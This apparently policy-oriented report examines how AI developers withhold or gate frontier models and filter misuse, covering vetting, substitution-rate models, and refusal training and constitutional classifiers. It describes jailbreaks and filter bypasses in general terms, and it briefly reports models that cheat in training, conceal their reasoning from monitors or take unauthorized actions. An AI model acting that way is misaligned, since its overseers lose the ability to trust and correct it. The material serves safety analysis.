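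Anthropic normally keeps users' requests and the model's answers for 30 days. Automated systems look for signs of misuse, and staff can review what they flag. Some customers are exempt from this storage. The company is also developing a system that would keep the data on the customer's own infrastructure while automated checks continue. Anthropic can limit or withdraw anyone's access if it sees a violation.

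OpenAI's rules are similar in most respects. Under its June 2026 overview of Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI), users may not resell access or extend it to their own customers, and no purchase guarantees access to the most permissive model. The application form for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's *Request access*, focuses more on how an institution governs itself. The institution must have procedures for reporting misconduct and preventing misuse by its own staff, name someone responsible for safety, and let only people with a defined need use the model.

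These checks are much better at establishing identity than intentions. A two-day review can confirm that an applicant is a real person with a plausible job, but it cannot rule out future misuse. Some requirements also rely on what applicants declare about themselves. Vetting still makes misuse riskier for the user, because the provider knows who holds the account and can usually review what they did. It probably works best against casual offenders and worst against an intelligence service that can set up a convincing company or recruit someone inside a real one.

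Storing users' requests for monitoring also creates a security risk. A security team's requests may describe flaws it has not yet fixed, and a month of these records would be valuable to anyone who broke into them. Defenders therefore have a legitimate reason to want the provider to store less, even though stored records are one of the provider's best means of catching misuse.

### The delays of November 2026

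On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay disclosing several new delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. It had found that its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard needed for more capable models. It had also limited employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

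Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports another delay, in which Anthropic postponed a model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company mainly wanted time to secure the weights against theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision.

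Johnson instead says the six weeks apply to the public release. Lotz's account is more likely to be right, because an Anthropic spokesperson had mentioned a delay to pretraining for security reasons a week earlier. If so, the company has not said how long the pause on releases will last.

The two delays address different dangers. Better classifiers make a finished model harder to misuse, but they don't protect against someone who steals the weights. A developer that doubts its own security is safest if it waits before training, because weights that don't exist yet can't be stolen. Waiting puts a company at a disadvantage when competition is close. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

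The release pause also shows that a developer cannot reuse the same safeguards indefinitely. Anthropic considered its classifiers good enough for the Fable models it had already released but not for the next ones, because a single failure with those could give a malicious user much more help.

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that better safeguards will be enough. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on November 24 that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. The companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

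Mills's sources are anonymous, and the report does not establish how many employees share these views. Much of their concern is about losing control of models rather than about people misusing them. They describe models that cheat to score well in training and conceal their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Vetting users would not solve this, because an honest user with a legitimate task could also lose control of such a model. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even when doing so was costly.

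### How withholding fails

Every partner, supplier and contractor with access to a withheld model gives outsiders another way in. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors within weeks of the announcement. It does not identify the group or describe what they did with the model. The incident shows that outsiders can get into even a small programme, and Anthropic has since admitted many more users. But the group apparently used the hosted model without obtaining its weights, and a provider that discovers this kind of intrusion can cut off access.

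Theft of the weights would be much worse because the developer could not undo it. Anthropic's decision to postpone training suggests it was not satisfied with its protection for the next model.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through distillation. The rival sends the model many requests and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Just Security attributes part of Chinese companies' success in matching American models to this method. Withholding a model makes distillation harder, because fewer people can collect answers and the developer knows who they are. Once a related model is public, filters can block answers about hacking, but they may not prevent all of the copying. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, and a public model shows those skills in ordinary work.

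Finally, other developers may reach the same level by themselves. In April, Graham expected this to take six to 18 months. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months. The Chinese company Zhipu AI came close sooner than either forecast. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattack tools without human help.

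Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against the protected Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 highly for cyber work in its own assessment, published 12 days earlier.

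So Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos could only affect who had this ability before it reached the public, less than half a year after the announcement. This resembles what happened with GPT-2, except that in 2026 the ability was plainly dangerous.

### Publicity, power and internal use

Since GPT-2, critics have accused AI developers of withholding models for publicity. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. The software developer Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, called such announcements "a great way to build buzz" but said he expected the caution over Mythos was warranted.

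Good evidence supports Willison's second point. The AI Security Institute's tests confirmed that Mythos Preview could do things no earlier model had done. Software maintainers outside Anthropic had also noticed a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, recalled that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong until they suddenly improved about a month earlier. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an outside business analysis, accepts that the cautious roll-out was justified, but adds that users apparently got past Fable's safeguards soon after its release.

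Anthropic also says it gave up part of its lead by waiting. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. He thinks it probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. This claim is harder to check. Amodei made it while answering a critic, and Graham had earlier explained that the company never formally planned a general release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also earned money from restricted access and gained attention in the months before it sold shares to the public. The danger is no less real for this, but outsiders should judge such announcements by tests they can verify, which were largely missing in 2019.

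The objection about power is harder to answer. A company that controls access to the best security tools can decide which customers, competitors and foreign governments will be better protected. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. According to Just Security, European allies felt sidelined and questioned why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. Schools, hospitals and small utilities may also have little choice but to move their systems to the few large companies with early access.

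Developers reply that they are widening access and making their criteria clearer. This is a reasonable answer for everyday defensive work, since an independent researcher can now apply to either company with little more than identification and a description of the work. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. For now, though, the companies write the rules and judge the applications, including repeat applications, which Anthropic accepts seven days after a rejection.

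Government involvement does not necessarily spread this power more widely. The US government helps decide who gets Specialized Access, even for applicants abroad. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Officials could use that time to look for dangers and protect public systems, but they could also prepare attacks, and rival states are likely to assume they will.

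But a developer that refused to choose between users would have to release the model to everyone, which would arm attackers, or to nobody, which would leave all of the power with the developer. Some selection is therefore hard to avoid with a model like Mythos Preview. The objection supports published criteria, independent appeals and access for foreign defenders more than it supports giving up vetting.

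Withholding also does not stop a developer from using the model to write software, conduct research and train its successors. Meanwhile, the public knows little about what the model can do. Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, according to Mills's sources. Mills also links unreleased models to some of the industry's most serious incidents, including an intrusion at Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the models in Anthropic's own incidents were running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. Internal models may therefore have fewer restrictions than public ones at the stage when their developers understand them least.

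Anthropic accepts much of this objection. Its spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company has restricted its employees' use of one model and given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to its own staff's. It will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. These measures let some outsiders see what the company is doing, but Anthropic adopted them voluntarily, and other developers don't have to follow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among the measures it proposes for legislation.

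## Whom a delay slows down

Withholding a model delays attackers, who have to look for another way to get the same capability, but it also delays defenders who don't have access. R Street, a US think tank, argued during the restrictions on Mythos that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable for longer when they have to wait for the strongest security tools, while attackers continue their work. If attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders do, a restriction can increase the advantage over defenders that it was meant to reduce.

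Security researchers faced a version of this problem long before AI models could hack, because they had to decide when to tell the public about software flaws.

### Earlier debates about disclosure

A person who finds a flaw in someone else's software can publish it at once, but this alerts criminals before a fix exists. Keeping the flaw secret is also risky, since somebody else may find it and the company that makes the software has little reason to fix it quickly. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator that gives the company a deadline. The best deadline in the model is long enough for the company to write a patch but short enough to put it under pressure. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible extension of 30 (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, *The Oracle's Gambit*, 2026).

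Such a deadline works only if few other people find the flaw in the meantime. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes a RAND study of a collection of secret flaws, in which someone else had a 5.7% chance of discovering a given flaw within a year and a less than 1% chance within 90 days. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier, 2017) reports a higher rate for a different set of more than 4,300 flaws, with at least two separate parties finding 15% to 20% of them within a year.

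AI seems to have made it more common for different people to find the same security flaw. Bagnall (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that Samba, a file-sharing program, now gets more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs. The Decoder describes a Linux flaw that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed to keep secret for five days while distributors prepared patches. Others had found it independently and broke the embargo within hours. Some developers on Bagnall's mailing list would now treat any flaw found with AI as already public. Bagnall counters that AI also makes it easier to turn a patch into an attack, so it matters more than before that everyone patches at the same time.

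Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* how far this experience applies to AI research. OpenAI had called the staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and some critics used the same comparison to argue for publishing sooner.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison was weaker than either side assumed. In their framework, the danger of publishing depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway ("counterfactual possession") and whether they could use it. Publication therefore most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves.

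The benefit to defenders depends largely on whether a good fix exists and how easily it spreads. Programmers can often patch software within weeks and distribute the patch over the internet. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system. Criminals who fake an executive's voice on the telephone exploit people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is even harder to change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more often than publishing software flaws does.

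Because models can now hack, part of the problem is again in software, which can be patched. These models have probably also widened the Goldilocks zone, because a person who could never have applied a research paper may be able to have a model carry out the attack.

### Substitution rates

Commey's model of release decisions quantifies counterfactual possession by giving each group a substitution rate, λ (lambda). This rate measures how quickly the group tends to find an adequate substitute while the developer withholds the AI model. λS is the rate for sophisticated attackers, and λD is the rate for the many defenders without early access. Each rate combines all the routes open to the group, from theft to waiting for a competitor's release.

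If a group's rate of finding a substitute stays constant at λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Suppose releasing the model immediately would give the group extra capability q. By time t, the release makes no difference if the group would have found a substitute anyway, so the average extra capability at that time is q·e^(−λt).

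Commey illustrates this with sophisticated attackers who find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders who find them at a rate of 0.70, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. After one year, release adds 0.39q to the attackers' expected capability and 0.50q to the defenders'. After two years, it adds 0.15q and 0.25q, because both groups are more likely to have found a substitute by then. If the capability is equally useful to both, defenders gain more from a release because they are slower to find substitutes.

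The result reverses if attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5. Release then adds 0.82q to attackers after one year and only 0.22q to defenders. This might happen if defenders could buy a competing product that attackers could not get. Release can also favour attackers if the capability is more useful for attack than for defence. With rates of 2 for attackers and 0.5 for defenders, release still adds slightly more to attackers if the capability is worth five times as much to them (0.68 against 0.61).

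Opportunistic attackers also weaken the case for release. They make little effort to find substitutes, so their substitution rate is close to zero and release gives them almost the full q. Release may therefore help defenders more than sophisticated attackers and still leave society worse off. Commey says that fast substitution by sophisticated attackers is not enough to justify releasing a model.

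In a simplified version of the model, there can be a threshold for λS above which society does better if the developer publishes the weights rather than controlling access. But if casual misuse or permanent harm is severe enough, publishing is worse however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) reaches a related conclusion about software flaws, that disclosure can be the best policy only if hackers can search for unknown flaws cheaply.

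In the extreme case, a state already has an equivalent model. Withholding another one does not limit that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm by others.

### The odds of a useful head start

A defender-first window gives selected defenders the model before the public gets it. To benefit from the head start, they have to put protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. Commey calculates the chance of this as:

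μ/(μ+λS) · (1−e^(−(μ+λS)τ))

Here μ (mu) is the rate at which the selected defenders turn access into working protection, and τ (tau) is the length of the window in years. The first part of the formula is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if there were no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

If μ is 2.5, defenders need about five months on average, and the chance of success is about 0.60 when the attackers' rate is 0.95 and the window is half a year. If μ is only 0.5, defenders need two years on average. The chance of success is then about 0.11 with a one-year window against attackers with a rate of 4, who typically find a substitute within months.

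A longer window helps less than one might expect. Doubling the first window to a year raises the chance from 0.60 to 0.70, and no window, however long, could raise it above 0.72. In the slow case, the chance cannot exceed one in nine. Once a window is reasonably long, a developer will usually achieve more by helping defenders work faster than by making the public wait longer. For some biological threats, there may be no protection available. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine. A few months' head start against a virus like that would help very little.

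Actual patching times give a rough idea of μ for software. CyberScoop reports that organisations studied by Verizon took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. If the rate were constant, this would correspond to a μ of about 6, faster than either of Commey's examples. But Verizon counts from when an organisation detects a flaw, whereas a defender with a new model may first have to find the flaw and write the patch. The organisations also fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to exploit.

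The formula also leaves out intrusions such as the unauthorized access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that this access began on the day of the announcement.

Landolt and colleagues make a stronger case for defender-first windows. They model a game in which a developer sets the length of the window, and a defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit the same flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker can either find the flaw and build an attack, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. If both sides upgrade from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender is hardly better off. If the defender gets Mythos Preview 168 days early, attack frequency is 0.27 again.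 Some form of defender-first window was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of their simulations.

This result depends heavily on the game's assumption that attackers remain one model generation behind until the window closes and cannot find a substitute elsewhere. Commey's formula, which drops this assumption, gives the same 168-day window a 58% chance of success with the fast-patching rates above and a 10% chance with the slow ones. The open-weight model GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in hacking, was available about 160 days after Anthropic's announcement, so a real 168-day window would have closed just after a substitute appeared.

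The 168-day figure also depends on the set-up. Landolt and colleagues calculated it as the best window for a game with two flaws, and with one flaw the best window is half as long. They had no measurements of how often each step in the race succeeds, so they had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the rates from test results. Their work supports giving defenders a head start, but developers can't use it to determine how long the head start should be.

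### Four policies compared

Commey also compares four release policies by their overall effect on society. The comparison counts the benefits of access, the harm attackers cause, the protection defenders provide, and a one-time penalty because nobody can recall published weights. Commey computes which policy does best under each of 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen of the inputs.

| Policy | Share of settings in which it does best | Conditions that favour it |
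|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Moderate casual misuse, fast substitution by attackers |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31.3% | More casual misuse, but large gains from eventually equipping many defenders |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | Severe casual misuse, slow substitution by attackers |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% | Very little casual misuse |

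The settings are spread evenly over ranges that Commey picked to illustrate the mechanisms. Nobody knows how likely each setting is in reality, so the 43.6% share for open weights with safeguards is not the probability that it is the right choice. The shares also depend on the ranges. Controlled access does best in 7.7% of settings with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, where it is almost level with open weights with safeguards at 33.4%. Many of the wins are also very close, including 118 of the 642 for the defender-first window.

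The comparison is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access does best in 25.3% of settings when the speed of sophisticated attackers is in the slowest quarter of its range, and in 12.9% when it is in the fastest. Casual misuse makes a much bigger difference, with the share rising from 2.5% when misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range to 38.2% when it is in the highest. The speed of sophisticated attackers may therefore matter less than how many ordinary criminals a release would equip, although much of the argument about withholding centers on speed.

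The success of open weights with safeguards also depends on how well the safeguards work. In Commey's standard example, they deter 62% of casual misuse and reduce the model's value to defenders by 13%. Deterrence is at least 30% in all 2,048 settings, an assumption that may be too optimistic for safeguards that users can remove.

A developer might not choose the policy that is best for society. Controlled access brings in subscription revenue whether or not it protects anyone, so a company may restrict a model for too long. Another company may publish weights too readily because this undercuts a rival's product and the harm from misuse falls on other people.

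### Testing the assumptions

Commey assumes constant rates, so attackers who have no substitute are as likely to find one in the first month as in the twentieth. In practice, a substitute often becomes available to many people on the day a competitor publishes a model. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in 2025. Such sudden arrivals after a lag can make a short window more valuable than the formula implies. If attackers could not get a substitute for six months, a five-month window with fast patching would succeed 65% of the time, compared with 55% under constant rates. Extending the window beyond six months would add nothing.

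The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But when a competitor publishes an open-weight model, both groups can download it the same day, which narrows the difference between their rates. They may still not be equally able to use it. Moonshot recommends running its Kimi K3 model on at least 64 specialised chips, which a state agency is more likely to have than a volunteer who maintains free software.

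In the model, a group either has an adequate substitute or has none, but a real substitute may be good enough for some tasks and not for others. The lag that AISI measured was shorter for individual hacking exercises than for attacks on whole simulated networks. Attackers might therefore start finding flaws with a substitute before it can run a complete intrusion, so a window could fail for one kind of attack while still working for another.

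Commey chose the number that represents the possibility of catastrophe in the comparison. The standard example gives publishing weights with safeguards a one-time penalty of 0.38 on the scale of Commey's model, and gives controlled access a penalty of zero. Publishing still comes out ahead, but raising its penalty to about 0.73 would reverse the order. None of the 2,048 settings puts it above 0.65. A penalty in this range may be reasonable for an AI model that makes ordinary cybercrime easier. For one that might help someone start a pandemic, the choice of penalty could decide the whole comparison, and Commey's model offers no way to estimate it.

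Commey acknowledges these gaps and lists six unmeasured quantities that the model depends on. They include the time sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute, the time defenders take to turn access into protection, and the harm done by people who could act only after a public release. Developers could collect some of this information, for example by recording when each early user installs a fix. Until they do, it is hard to tell whether privileged access gave defenders a useful head start or protected nobody.

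Commey's substitution rates include future releases by competitors, which Shevlane and Dafoe advised researchers to leave out of their decisions. If every developer treats publishing as harmless because somebody else is about to publish, dangerous capabilities may spread sooner than any of them wanted. Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Commey's approach suits a single company that has no influence over its foreign competitors, since withholding may achieve little if they are about to release something similar. It is less suitable for a government or an industry body that writes rules for many developers, because those rules would affect how soon substitutes appear.

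## Filtering requests and watching accounts on a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model can check every request and answer, and can watch how customers behave over time. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to produce a toxin. An input classifier may block the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may refuse, because its developer trained it to. If the model starts to answer, an output classifier can stop the answer partway. The provider may also store the conversation, and a later check may lead its staff to investigate and close the account.

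Each of these safeguards misses some misuse and interferes with some legitimate work. Developers combine them so that one can catch what another misses, an approach called defence in depth.

### Refusal training

To teach a model to refuse, a developer trains it on examples of dangerous requests with suitable refusals, or rewards it during training for refusing such requests. The developer also includes harmless requests on similar subjects, so that the model doesn't refuse everything that mentions chemistry. The trained model can recognise many dangerous requests that its developer never thought of, and refusing takes no extra computing. Refusals often stop people who ask openly and give up when the model first refuses.

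But the model sees only the user's words, so it can't check whether someone who claims to be a toxicologist is one. It is also trained to help people who have legitimate reasons for asking, and an attacker can exploit this by inventing a reason.

The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark gives some idea of how much an invented reason can matter. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) presents the first results, published in July, covering nearly 2,500 answers from 23 models with downloadable weights and four closed models. The testers asked each question once, with no follow-up and no jailbreak.

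The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the dangerous content, so a test that checked only the opening words would have counted these answers as safe. The testers also varied the stated purpose of requests for the same technical content. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user admitted wanting to cause harm, and with 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. The 42% figure is probably the better guide to what attackers would get, since they have little reason to announce their plans. However, a model that ignored stated purposes would have to treat real researchers and attackers alike.

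Refusal rates also varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests for help with planning or avoiding detection. Developers seem to have trained their models most thoroughly on the threats that come to mind first.

The testers checked whether the answers added anything to web search results by having an AI agent run equivalent searches and collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time. They then graded the difference. About a third of the models' answers gave usable help beyond the search results. Nine of the 27 models produced at least one answer about weapons that was accurate and detailed enough to act on. However, each model gave about 90 answers on average, and a single such answer was enough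 for a model to be counted. The comparison also depends on how well the agent searched, and the testers did not measure whether a real person could have used the answers.

The benchmark's questions were also all in English and covered only 26 of the about 150 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has identified. The organisation calls its results a conservative minimum, because a real attacker could ask again or try a jailbreak. That is reasonable for any one model, but the averages are a poor guide to the most widely used services. Two of the 27 models were versions from which other people had deliberately removed the safety training, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Assuming every model answered the same number of questions, the refusal rate without these two would be about 61%. Claude, made by Anthropic, and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The benchmark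 graded only the answers, so it did not test whether a provider would have noticed the user afterwards and closed the account.

### Constitutional classifiers

Refusal training is much less effective against jailbreaks than against plain questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried a set of jailbreaks on one of Anthropic's models, which refused only 14% of them without further protection. They then added classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs.

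The classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. The constitution for chemical weapons allows subjects such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but forbids others, such as acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model write questions and answers for each category. They translated and reworded the results, added known kinds of jailbreak, and trained the classifiers on this material. When a new threat appears, they can revise the rules and generate new training material without waiting for real attacks.

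The input classifier reads the request. After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the model if the estimate passes a threshold. It can catch a dangerous answer to a request that looked innocent. Because it works while the model is writing, users can start reading before the answer is finished.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering 405 people up to $15,000 to break it. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that got all ten forbidden questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give, but the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, which was not the one people had spent those hours attacking, refused over 95% of jailbreaks in an automated test. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7%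 more computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, found one universal jailbreak.

Anthropic replaced this system in January 2026, after further testing showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers. An answer may look harmless to a filter that checks it without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" that checks the question and answer together. It halved the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks but needed 50% more computation than the two old classifiers.

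To reduce the computation needed, the researchers split the work into two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally as it writes. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe gives a high score, a separate exchange classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. The probe can be oversensitive because it can't block an answer on its own. During a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

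Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs:

| Design | Extra computing (old design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

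The clearest improvement is that the final design needs less computing. Anthropic says it uses about 1% as much as running the model does, down from 23.7%. A company is much more likely to keep a safeguard running on every request when it adds so little computing.

Better training and tuning, rather than the new design, probably account for most of the fall in wrongful refusals. Anthropic advertises an 87% reduction, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but when the researchers rebuilt the old design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of live requests.

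The evidence on jailbreaks is encouraging but thin. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final design over about 1,700 hours and found one serious jailbreak, which failed on at least one of the eight test questions. At the rate for the two-stage design above it in the table, they would have expected to find about 1.7 serious jailbreaks, so the difference between the two designs could easily be chance. The result also depends on who does the testing. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, with considerable effort and automated tools, although nobody in the programme had found one.

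Some jailbreaks that worked against the old classifiers also made the model less competent, and so less useful to the attacker. In one test, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32%. Other jailbreaks reduced its competence less, and attackers will probably look for those.

### Claude Fable 5

The classifiers in these tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a narrow set of subjects that most users never ask about. Anthropic needed broader filters for Claude Fable 5, because programmers look for flaws in software every day and their requests look much like an attacker's.

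Anthropic dealt with this uncertainty by blocking many requests that it believed were harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the blocked area between clearly safe and possibly harmful requests a "safety margin". With a wide margin, a classifier allows only requests that look very clearly safe. This lets fewer dangerous requests through and makes jailbreaks less useful, because an attacker who gets slightly past the filter may only get help with something harmless that the filter had blocked as a precaution.

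When the system blocked a request, it passed the request to the older Opus 4.8 and told the user. It did the same with suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests. The hand-over makes the classifier's mistakes less harmful, since a student whom it wrongly flags still gets a decent answer. This works only as long as the weaker model can safely answer the questions that Fable is not allowed to.

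In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that hand-overs happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. An outside partner sent the model harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can notice and stop them before anyone uses them widely.

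The filter affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but these were not spread evenly across users. Someone who used Fable to write marketing copy might never have triggered it, while a biologist would have triggered it constantly, because Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold the whole model back from everyone for weeks or months while the company developed a more precise classifier.

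The company narrowed the filter in August. It rewrote the biology constitution with advice from inside and outside experts, described the harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related hand-overs fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

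Anthropic first tightened its filters on hacking and later loosened them. In June, Amazon researchers got past the filters, which led the US government to restrict the model for some weeks. After the bypass, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic began to let users search for software flaws, though not develop attacks that exploit them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports an average of about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of its programming tool Claude Code.

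Part of this improvement came from Anthropic permitting work it had previously forbidden, because it decided that finding flaws is useful enough to defenders to justify the risk. The 60% therefore overstates how much better the classifier became at telling safe requests from dangerous ones.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when real misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions, of which 10 are malicious, and a classifier flags 99% of malicious sessions and 0.5% of innocent ones. It would flag about 50,000 innocent sessions and about 10 malicious ones.

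- Malicious sessions flagged: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, or about 10.
- Innocent sessions flagged: 0.005 × 9,999,990, or about 50,000.

A flagged session then has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being malicious. If staff spent five minutes on each flagged session, reviewing them all would take more than 4,000 hours. A provider that closed every flagged account would punish thousands of innocent people for each attacker it stopped.

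Reducing false alarms matters far more here than improving detection further. A classifier that caught every malicious session would find one extra attacker in every 100 million sessions. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05%, the share of requests that Anthropic's 2026 system refuses, would flag 450,000 fewer innocent sessions in the same 100 million.

The result also depends heavily on how common misuse is. If 10,000 of the 10 million sessions were malicious, about one in six flagged sessions would be a real case. Attempts at fraud or ordinary hacking may be that common, while attempts to build a biological weapon are presumably very rare. Nobody knows the true numbers, because a provider can count only the misuse it discovers.

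A sensible provider matches its response to the strength of the evidence. A single flag may justify sending a request to a weaker model, because a mistake would do an innocent user little harm. Closing an account or reporting someone to the police calls for much more, such as a second check, a pattern of suspicious requests, or a person's judgement.

### When safeguards fail together

A second filter helps most when it fails on different requests from the first. Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of dangerous requests. If their failures are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous requests get past both. If the second filter misses half of the requests the first one missed, 5% get through. If both fail on the same requests, 10% get through and the second filter adds nothing.

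Cunningham and colleagues found evidence of this in their own system. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more jailbreaks than combining two classifiers, even though the second classifier required much more computation than the probe. The researchers had trained them all on similar material, so the advantage probably came from the probe measuring the model's internal activity instead of its text.

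*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer safeguard called self-assessment. After Claude answers a user, it receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It then reports whether the conversation may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little computing because the model has already processed the conversation.

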